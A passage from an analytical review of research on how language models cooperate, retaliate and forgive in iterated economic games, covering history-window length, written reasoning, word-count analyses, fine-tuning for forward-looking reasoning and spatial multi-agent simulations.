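These results don't conflict with the recovery that Liu and colleagues produced. They added invented cooperation to the record, renewed it before every move, and used a partner that could cooperate in return. Monoli and colleagues only removed information, and their opponent never cooperated. A better test of whether forgetting permits forgiveness would use an opponent that defects for 14 rounds and then cooperates. Researchers could erase the defections from the record in half of the games and compare how soon the models returned to cooperation with and without the erasure.

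## Whether written reasoning makes a model less forgiving

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues told each model to think about the rules and the visible rounds, in no more than 500 words, before choosing a move. To test whether this written reasoning contributed to the fall in cooperation, they repeated the sweep with a prompt that asked for only the move and forbade any explanation. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and each model again played copies of itself three times at every window.

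### The prisoner's dilemma with and without reasoning

Five of the seven models cooperated almost every time in both versions whenever they could see at least one past round, so the other two give a more useful comparison.

| Rounds in view | GPT-OSS-20B, move only | GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning | Mistral-7B, move only | Mistral-7B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0% | 47.4% | 100% | 81.7% |
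| 1 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 92.1% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 36.2% | 100% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 23.4% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 20 | 71.4% | 16.7% | 100% | 94.3% |
| 40 | 30.5% | 12.3% | 100% | 91.3% |
| 80 | 25.3% | 20.6% | 100% | 85.3% |

With 20 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 55 percentage points more often when it gave only a move than when it also wrote out its reasoning. With 80 in view, the gap was 5 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The model's cooperation rate fell by 71.5 points between windows of 2 and 80 rounds with or without reasoning, but reasoning made the fall happen at shorter windows.

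Mistral-7B never defected when it gave only a move, so there were no defections to forgive. When it wrote out its reasoning and could see 80 rounds, it defected in about 15% of its moves. That doesn't settle whether it forgave less, because under the formula from the first section, different levels of forgiveness can produce the same cooperation rate. A rate of about 85% fits a player that cooperates after 98% of its partner's cooperative moves and 12% of its partner's defections, but also one that cooperates after 90% of the cooperative moves and 58% of the defections.

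Reasoning also reduced cooperation when the prompt showed no past rounds. When the models gave only a move, they all cooperated at least 87% of the time. With reasoning, the rates ranged from 82% for Mistral-7B down to 3% for Gemma-3-12B. Forgiveness can't explain this difference, because the prompt contained no defections to forgive. A more likely explanation is that reasoning about a single round leads models to defect because defecting has the higher payoff.

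### Each model's worst game

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the memory curse. As evidence, they list, for each model, the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation most when 80 rounds were visible. The last column below adds the difference in cooperation with and without reasoning when two rounds were visible, calculated from their results.

| Model | Game | Move only, 80 rounds | With reasoning, 80 rounds | Gap at 80 | Gap at 2 |
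|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust Game | 100% | 6.9% | 93 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Traveler's Dilemma | 85.2% | 8.0% | 77 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Traveler's Dilemma | 100% | 35.3% | 65 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | Public Goods | 100% | 50.3% | 50 | 25 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | Public Goods | 69.7% | 45.8% | 24 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Trust Game | 20.6% | 3.4% | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Public Goods | 9.0% | 4.0% | 5 | 4 |

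They chose the worst game for each model because an average over all four would include games in which a model always cooperates, with or without reasoning. That concern is fair, but the selection makes the effect look much larger than it usually was. The gaps in the table average 47 points, while across all 28 combinations of model and game, reasoning lowered cooperation by about 10 points on average at the same window. It lowered the rate in 17 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and raised it in four.

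The gap at 80 rounds also combines two effects. Reasoning may reduce cooperation at any window length, and it may make a longer window more harmful. About half of Llama-3.3-70B's 93-point gap was already present with two rounds visible. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B shows the second effect most clearly, since its gap grew from 8 points to 77.

At the other extreme, GPT-OSS-120B almost stopped cooperating with or without written reasoning. Its contributions in the Public Goods Game fell from 79.6% to 9.0% when it gave only a move, and from 75.4% to 4.0% when it also wrote out its reasoning.

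### Games in which reasoning helped

With 80 rounds of history visible, Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the Public Goods Game when it gave only a move, but it contributed 53.0% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. In the Trust Game, reasoning raised its cooperation from 5.7% to 51.2% with two rounds visible and from 0.1% to 9.5% with 80. The longer history lowered cooperation in that game by more percentage points with reasoning than without, but only because cooperation started higher.

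Reasoning increased cooperation even more for Llama-4-Scout-17B in the Traveler's Dilemma. With 40 rounds in view, the model's cooperation rate rose from 0.2% without reasoning to 95.6% with it, but its payoff rose only from 4.00 to 4.68 points a round. The payoff of 4.00 suggests that, without reasoning, both copies kept claiming 4, just short of the 5 that counts as cooperation.

### An unexplained jump at three rounds

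Oddly, when the models don't write out their reasoning, several of them cooperate much more or much less with three rounds in view than with two or five.

| Model and game | Move only, 2 rounds | Move only, 3 rounds | Move only, 5 rounds | With reasoning, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods | 0.0% | 79.2% | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Traveler's Dilemma | 100% | 64.0% | 100% | 67.1% |
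| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 5.7% | 52.1% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 100% | 60.9% | 100% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Traveler's Dilemma | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Public Goods | 100% | 74.7% | 99.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Public Goods | 49.2% | 50.9% | 52.2% | 41.8% |

Liu and colleagues don't explain the break. The models' payoffs jump at the same window, so it is not a typing error in the cooperation rates. For the models that jump, the cooperation rates at three rounds are close to those with reasoning, so these models may have received the reasoning prompt, or something similar, by mistake. The two GPT-OSS models don't jump. Until the cause is known, it is safer to leave the three-round results out of the comparison, as the first table in this section does.

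### Did the GPT-OSS models stop reasoning?

OpenAI designed the two GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer. The move-only prompt's instruction not to provide an explanation doesn't rule out that reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't report any setting that controlled it, so both models may have reasoned before returning an answer that contained only a move.

If they did, the test compared two kinds of reasoning for these models. That could help explain why both cooperated much less as the window grew, whichever prompt they received. It would also weaken the earlier conclusion, based on GPT-OSS-120B, that cooperation can collapse without reasoning. Llama-4-Scout-17B provides some independent support for that conclusion. When it gave only a move, its cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 42.7% with two rounds in view to 10.2% with 80.

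Comparing models that have built-in reasoning with models that lack it may not isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had older models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, and newer models with it, such as GPT-5.2, play 20 rounds against scripted partners. The newer models' choices depended mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and less consistently on its facial expressions. But de Melo and colleagues warn that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training. The scripted partners were either generous throughout or exploitative throughout, so the study did not test whether models forgive a partner that defects once and then tries to make peace.

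Reasoning models also differ greatly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same ten-round game. In the sample responses, GPT-5 Nano defects because defection has a higher payoff whatever the partner does, while Claude cooperates after a betrayal.

### Counting words in 378,000 explanations

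Liu and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of why cooperation fell, counting words from two lists in more than 378,000 texts. The cooperative list includes "trust", "mutual", "long-term", "forgive" and "tit for tat". The defensive list includes "risk", "betray", "punish", "exploit" and "suspicious". The table gives the counts per 1,000 words of reasoning, combined across the four games.

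| Model | Cooperative words, 2 rounds in view | Cooperative words, 80 rounds | Defensive words, 2 rounds | Defensive words, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 | 37.9 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 30.4 | 28.3 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.8 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.6 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 12.9 |

Cooperative words became less frequent in every model, falling by more than half in GPT-OSS-20B, while defensive words stayed about as frequent as before. The researchers interpret this as a loss of cooperative intent rather than a growth in suspicion. Longer restatements of the game history can't explain the whole drop, because the extra text would dilute both groups of words about equally.

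A second pair of word lists covers forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and terms about risk and past behaviour. When models could see 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up an average of 50% of the matched terms in the ten combinations of model and game where cooperation stayed at 95% or higher. The average was 34% in the other 18 combinations.

These counts fit the idea that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, but cooperation could also lead to more forward-looking reasoning. A model whose partner keeps cooperating has more reason to write about mutual benefit than a model stuck in mutual defection does.

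The lists also ignore context. "Mutual" counts as cooperative even in "mutual defection", and so does "optimal" when a model calls defection the optimal move. "Punish" counts as defensive even when a model cooperates because its partner might punish a defection. In the second pair of lists, "consistently" counts against forward-looking reasoning, although Llama-4-Scout-17B used it to describe two players who had always cooperated. A longer record gives a model more patterns to describe, good or bad.

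A model can mention defection in its written reasoning and still cooperate. Liu and colleagues found that, with 80 rounds in view, some models that mostly cooperated mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their texts. They suggest that these models notice the negative evidence and override it. But a model can also mention defection when it considers its own options, without seeing any in the record.

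Even a careful reading of each text would not show whether the stated reasons produced the move. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analyses 8,807 private texts from models working on a different collaboration task and acknowledges that such reasoning may justify a choice rather than determine it. In that task, GPT-4.1-mini rarely wrote about withholding help but still performed badly because it lacked competence.

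### What the sample texts add

Two samples from Gemma-3-12B in the Trust Game illustrate the researchers' explanation. With two rounds visible, the model responded to its partner's defection by writing "I will switch to A0", the code for cooperation. Its stated aim was to break the pattern and improve its long-term average. With 80 rounds visible, it wrote that "Player 1 continues to consistently choose A1" and chose to keep defecting.

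The first text clearly shows the model trying to reconcile with its partner. But it comes from round 3 and the second from round 256, so the model also had very different evidence about its partner. A fairer comparison would use a text from round 256 of a game with two rounds in view, or show the model the same long record with and without the older rounds.

GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning shows more specifically how a group can become stuck. In a Public Goods Game with 20 rounds in view, the model's plan was to contribute only after both other players had contributed together. If all three players follow that rule after contributions have stopped, nobody will contribute again, because each is waiting for the other two.

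The same model's sample text from round 500, with 80 rounds in view, only repeats the result of the previous round before giving a move. It shows no deliberation, such as an argument for holding a grudge. If many of its late texts were like this, the two versions of the prompt would have differed little in practice, which could explain the similar cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds in view. However, a single sample from another game is weak evidence.

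### Training a model to look ahead

To test whether forward-looking reasoning actually causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to produce more of it. They collected reasoning that six models had written in the Public Goods Game and selected examples in four steps:

1. They kept texts that contained forward-looking keywords, which removed about 28%, and drew a random sample of 12,000 from the rest.
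2. Llama-3.3-70B graded these for forward-looking content, coherence and specific use of the history. High scores on all three left 5,124 texts.
3. A word count removed texts in which forward-looking terms did not outnumber the others, leaving 4,285.
4. To avoid near-copies, they kept at most three texts with the same opening, leaving 1,843. They trained on 1,751 and used 92 for validation.

They then trained the model with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The trained model played copies of itself in all four games.

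| Game | Original, 2 rounds in view | Trained, 2 rounds | Original, 80 rounds | Trained, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9% | 100% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public Goods | 74.9% | 99.9% | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Trust Game | 37.8% | 92.1% | 34.8% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 25.2% | 71.0% | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The improvement is large and carries over to three games that were not in the training data. It also shows that a longer window doesn't have to reduce cooperation in this model. But in the prisoner's dilemma and the Public Goods Game, the original Mistral-7B did just as well as the trained model with 80 rounds in view when it gave only a move. The other two games were the only ones where training helped more than removing the reasoning.

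What the model learned is less certain. Liu and colleagues selected texts for their style, not their final move, but 98% of the selected texts ended in cooperation. A model trained on them could learn to look ahead, or simply to cooperate. The researchers accept that their selection doesn't rule out the second possibility.

They argue that the model did more than memorise a code for cooperation, partly because the prisoner's dilemma used labels that never appeared in training. But their published prompts for that game and the Public Goods game both use the codes A0 and A1, with A0 for cooperation. The Trust Game uses the same codes. The Traveler's Dilemma is better evidence, because A0 is the least cooperative claim and cooperation requires A3. The model's high cooperation rates in that game show that it was not simply repeating A0, but it could still have learned to pick whatever option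 is best for everyone.

Liu and colleagues don't report any games between the trained model and a scripted defector. Near-total cooperation between two copies of the model, like other self-play results, doesn't show how it would treat a defector. If it had learned to cooperate with anyone, a constant defector could exploit it in every round.

The Traveler's Dilemma gives limited evidence of how the trained model responds to defection. At windows of 5, 20 and 40 rounds, one or two of the eight runs collapsed into low claims. The trained model therefore does not cooperate unconditionally, and in those runs it failed to restore cooperation after losing it.

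The researchers could separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the moves by training a second copy of the model on cooperative texts without forward-looking reasoning. They could also test both copies against an opponent that always defects and one that defects only once.

### How a choice changes while the model reasons

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examines how a model's choice develops during its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, played 50 games against each of five scripted opponents. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the model could see the ten most recent. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and measured how likely it was to cooperate if it had to answer at that point. The next table compares this likelihood at the start and end of the reasoning. It leaves out grim trigger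 because the best response to that opponent depends on whether the model has already defected.

| Opponent | Best response | Chance of cooperating before reasoning | Chance after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 73% | 17% |
| Always defects | Defect | 66% | 6% |
| Random | Defect | 68% | 13% |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning made the model much less cooperative with every opponent here. This improved its play in the first three cases but was a mistake against tit for tat. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best response to tit for tat if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, and the prompt put that chance at 70%.

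The high rates before reasoning are weak evidence of forgiveness. They are nearly the same for all four opponents, which suggests a general tendency to cooperate rather than a judgement about the partner. They also come from interrupting a model that had reasoned in every earlier round, so they don't show how a game played entirely without reasoning would have gone.

Against tit for tat, the model's average chance of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. As rounds of mutual defection built up, it increasingly misidentified its opponent as one that always defects. The window made this error easy because, after ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record is the same for both opponents. A longer window would still include tit for tat's cooperative opening, so more history could have helped the model forgive, but the researchers used only one window size.

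In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had first identified tit for tat correctly and then rejected it. In one example, from round 10, it had reached the right answer by about the 50th sentence of its reasoning. Around the 67th, it returned to its own defection in round 3. A few sentences later it had rejected tit for tat as an explanation, and its chance of defecting began to rise. This is direct evidence that rereading an old round can turn a model away from cooperation, but it is only one example.

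The study gives another reason for caution about word counts. It used a technique that estimates, from activity inside the network, which words the model is close to producing. In 71% of rounds, these estimates included words about punishment or retaliation that never appeared in the written reasoning, so counting written words would miss them. The estimates are approximate, and the study covers only one medium-sized model.

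### Naming tit for tat without following the game

Models can also write about a well-known strategy because they recognise the game. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested this by swapping the payoffs for "cooperate" and "defect". In the swapped game, both players do better if both "defect", so a model that follows the payoffs should reverse its choice. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo each made the first move 20 times under each condition. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose "defect", or its replacement in the neutral version.

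| Wording | With reasoning, normal payoffs | With reasoning, swapped | Move only, normal payoffs | Move only, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Omits the name but keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% | 35% | 0% | 70% |
| Calls the options X and Y | 5% | 100% | 25% | 70% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", even after the swap had made it the selfish option. In their sample reasoning from the swapped game, both relied on the game's name and the usual advice about it rather than on the payoffs, citing tit for tat as a good strategy that starts by cooperating.

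Reasoning made GPT-4o less responsive to the swap when the prompt kept the familiar words, but more responsive when it used neutral ones. This contrast suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on how the experimenter describes the game, though with only 20 runs per condition, the difference between 35% and 70% is uncertain.

This also matters for the word counts, because Liu and colleagues treat "tit for tat" as a cooperative term. A model may write the phrase because it recognises the game, without planning to follow that strategy. Ong recorded only the first round, before there was anything to forgive, so these runs can't show whether a model that names tit for tat would go back to cooperating when its partner does.

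## Agents that move among neighbours with short and long memories

In the experiments so far, a model whose partner defected could retaliate or forgive, but it could not leave. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) adds that option. Its 100 agents move around a two-dimensional world, where distance represents how close two agents are socially, and play the prisoner's dilemma with whoever is nearby. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, makes every agent's choices. The study appeared in April 2026, and the researchers later revised it.

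### One step of the simulation

The world is a square 500 units wide whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. Each agent plays with every other agent within 50 units. A run lasts 500 steps, and at each step the program sends a separate prompt for each agent, containing:

- the rules, the payoffs and an instruction to maximise its cumulative payoff;
- the agent's personality scores, position, current move and total score;
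- the distance, direction and current move of each neighbour;
- the agent's most recent interactions with each of those neighbours, with the step, both moves and its own payoff.

The memory length is the number of interactions listed per neighbour, and the researchers compared lengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each agent answers with a distance to move (up to 20 units), a direction, a choice to cooperate or defect, and a reason of one or two sentences. All agents choose at the same time. The program then moves them, flips each choice with 3% probability, and calculates the payoffs.

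Memory length differs from the history window in two ways. First, an agent with memory length 0 still sees its neighbours' current moves, so the nearest equivalent is a window of one round. Second, memory counts meetings instead of steps. If an agent moves away from a defector, the defection stays the latest entry in its record of that neighbour and returns to the prompt when the two next meet, perhaps hundreds of steps later. If they had kept playing, newer moves would have pushed it out of memory.

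The base payoffs are 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating with a defector. Nearby neighbours count for more:

payoff = Σ base payoff / (1 + distance), summed over all neighbours

In the paper's illustrative example, a cooperating agent has a cooperator 20 units away and a defector 10 units away. It gets 1/21 − 2/11, a loss of about 0.13 points. It then switches to defection and moves 17 units away from the defector, which takes it closer to the cooperator. If both neighbours stay where they are and repeat their choices, the cooperator, now 7 units away, loses 0.25 points and the defector only 0.04. Because an agent makes one choice for all its neighbours, it can't retaliate against one without hurting the others, and it can treat them differently only by moving closer to some and away from others.

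### Cooperation and clustering at each memory length

The table gives averages over ten runs at each length, all with personality scores.

| Memory length | Cooperation rate | Average number of neighbours | Typical course of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | Cooperators gather into a large, stable cluster |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.75 | Cooperative clusters repeatedly form and collapse |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.65 | Some early grouping, then growing isolation |
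| 3 | 7.8% | 2.48 | Agents quickly scatter and defect |

Most of the fall in cooperation, 64 points, comes with the first remembered interaction. This is surprising because that interaction adds at most one older pair of moves and a payoff per neighbour to what the agent could already see. By length 3, Gemini was choosing to cooperate only about 5% of the time, after accounting for the random flips, which alone would produce a cooperation rate of 3%.

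If the agents stood at random positions, each would have about 3.1 neighbours. At lengths 2 and 3 they had fewer, which suggests that they were avoiding each other. They had good reason to, because the average payoff from an encounter, before the adjustment for distance, is 2c − 1, where c is the cooperation rate. Agents therefore gain from encounters on average only when more than half of all moves are cooperative. At the 26% rate seen with length 1, an agent loses about half a point in an average encounter, while an agent with no neighbours gets 0. In the two-player games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players could not avoid each other, and even mutual defection earned each of them 1 point.

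### With and without personality scores

In these runs, the program gave each agent a random score between 0 and 1, drawn around an average of 0.5, on each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Hishiki and colleagues also ran the simulation without any scores, three times at each memory length. They report that memory still had an effect, but that cooperation largely survived with longer memories instead of collapsing as it had with the scores. They attribute this to Gemini's own cooperative disposition.

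The personality scores may matter because the model has to act like a particular person, who may be anxious or disagreeable. With one interaction in memory, more agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55) and more neurotic ones somewhat less (−0.23). In the paper's example, the agent gives its high neuroticism as the reason it defected. But the scores also make the agents differ from one another, and a few who defect readily could set off retaliation among the rest. Giving every agent the same average scores would show whether the role-playing or the differences among agents were responsible.

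Personality prompts don't always reduce cooperation. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) assigned the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types to copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and had them play two-player games of 20 rounds. Cooperation averaged 49% with these prompts, compared with 7% when the prompts mentioned no personalities.

Qiu also removed the history of play while keeping the personalities, and cooperation stayed almost the same, at 49.3% compared with 49.0%. Qiu concludes that personality drives these agents more than reciprocity does. However, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoffs imply that the two players made the same move in about 62% of rounds when they could see the history and 54% when they couldn't. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both more common with the history, by similar amounts, so the overall cooperation rate barely changed.

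### The tone of the agents' explanations

To find out why memory suppressed cooperation, Hishiki and colleagues analysed the reasons agents gave for their choices. They picked out sentences containing any of ten words about memory, such as "past", "history" and "previous". A small language model trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones then scored each sentence from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The researchers treat a positive score as a sign that the agent saw its memory as grounds for cooperation, and a negative score as a sign of caution.

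Over whole runs, the average fell from about +0.85 at length 0 to about −0.45 at length 3. That could reflect how the runs turned out, since agents surrounded by defectors have little positive to report. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for the first 30 steps, before cooperation had settled, and the average still fell, from about +0.4 to about −0.1.

The shift appears early, but 30 steps is long enough for the populations to have diverged. An agent can travel 600 units in that time, and no two points in this world are more than 354 units apart. The gap between lengths 0 and 3 was also much smaller in the early phase, about 0.5 points instead of 1.3. Scores from the first few steps, when the populations were still close to their random starting positions, would be more convincing.

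Like the word counts from two- and three-player games, the scoring can't separate a pessimistic reading of the record from an accurate report of a bad one. A sentence that mentions a neighbour's past defection is likely to sound negative even if the agent forgives it. The answer format also puts the reason after the move, so the text may justify a choice the model has already made. As a next step, Hishiki and colleagues propose having agents reason before they choose.

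### A second model, since withdrawn

The first version of the paper also included Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, whose agents, unlike Gemini's, cooperated more when they remembered more. Over ten runs at each memory length, cooperation rose from 28% with no memory to 56%, 63% and 77% with one, two and three remembered interactions. The researchers concluded that the effect of memory depends on the model. The revised version leaves out the Gemma results "pending further validation", so they can't yet support that conclusion.

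Gemma's agents behaved oddly with no memory. They defected most of the time but still had about 24 neighbours each, although at that cooperation rate they would have scored better alone. The program may also have distorted the results, because when it could not read an answer, it left the agent in place and recorded cooperation. This happened in fewer than 1% of Gemini's decisions. If it happened often with Gemma, and more often as the prompts grew longer, cooperation would appear to rise with memory even if the model's choices had not changed.

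### Less forgiveness or different neighbours?

Fewer cooperative moves could mean that Gemini's agents forgave less, or that they met different neighbours. An agent that remembers a defection may leave, which breaks up the cluster, and its next neighbours may be strangers or defectors. The simulation doesn't separate these explanations, and the reported cooperation rates can't either, because they cover all moves. In Liu and colleagues' games, every player kept the same opponents, so a change of partners can't explain the fall in cooperation there.

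Crowding also complicates the comparison. Suppose an agent applies windowed grim trigger to all its neighbours, and it sits in a cluster of 17 who always choose to cooperate. Because of the random flips, at least one neighbour will have defected in the latest round about 40% of the time, and in the last three rounds about 79% of the time. With a single partner, the figures are 3% and 9%. An unforgiving rule that does little harm between two players can therefore destroy cooperation in a crowd, and a longer memory makes the damage there much worse.

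Even the agents' movements may not be reliable evidence that they sought out or avoided particular neighbours. Defecting agents tended to drift left and cooperating ones towards the upper right, which Hishiki and colleagues suspect reflects a bias in the model. Agents that move in the same direction at the same speed stay together, so cooperators and defectors could separate without any of them avoiding the others.

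Setting the maximum speed to zero would be a simple test. The agents would keep their original neighbours, so any remaining effect of memory could not come from movement. Another option is to control directly who meets whom. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed neighbours with neighbours reshuffled every round, though it does not vary memory length.

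### Fixed partners and a new partner every round

*CoopEval* comes closer to separating the effects, because it varies the history window both with a fixed partner and with a partner drawn at random each round. Players cannot choose whom they meet in either case. When partners change, the prompt shows how the new partner behaved in its last few rounds with other players. In one version, it also shows how those players had behaved before. The six model set-ups include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

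The payoffs in its prisoner's dilemma are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the average payoff minus 1 equals the cooperation rate. By this calculation, players who could see three rounds cooperated about 77% of the time with a fixed partner, 41% with changing partners, and 36% when they also saw the records of their partners' earlier opponents.

The researchers then tried windows of two, three and four rounds. When partners changed, cooperation was higher with shorter windows. When the partner was fixed, they found that play did not depend on the window, although the average payoff implies about 85% cooperation with two rounds in view, 8 percentage points more than with three. These games were also too short to reveal much, because the chance of another round was only 80%. About half of the games reached round 4, the first in which windows of two and three rounds show different histories.

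The result with changing partners suggests that a longer record can reduce cooperation even when players can't avoid each other. It doesn't directly measure forgiveness, because the defections in the record were against someone else. Some may have been fair retaliation, but a player who sees only the partner's own record may be unable to tell.

*CoopEval* suggests that the models handle extensive histories badly. This is plausible when the record branches out to earlier opponents, but less so when it lists only a few rounds. The paper also found that when partners changed, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet, which points to a different problem. Partners without a history appear only in the first round, so this may partly reflect a habit of opening with cooperation. But Gemini's agents in the moving world also became much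 less cooperative as soon as their prompts included a single past interaction.
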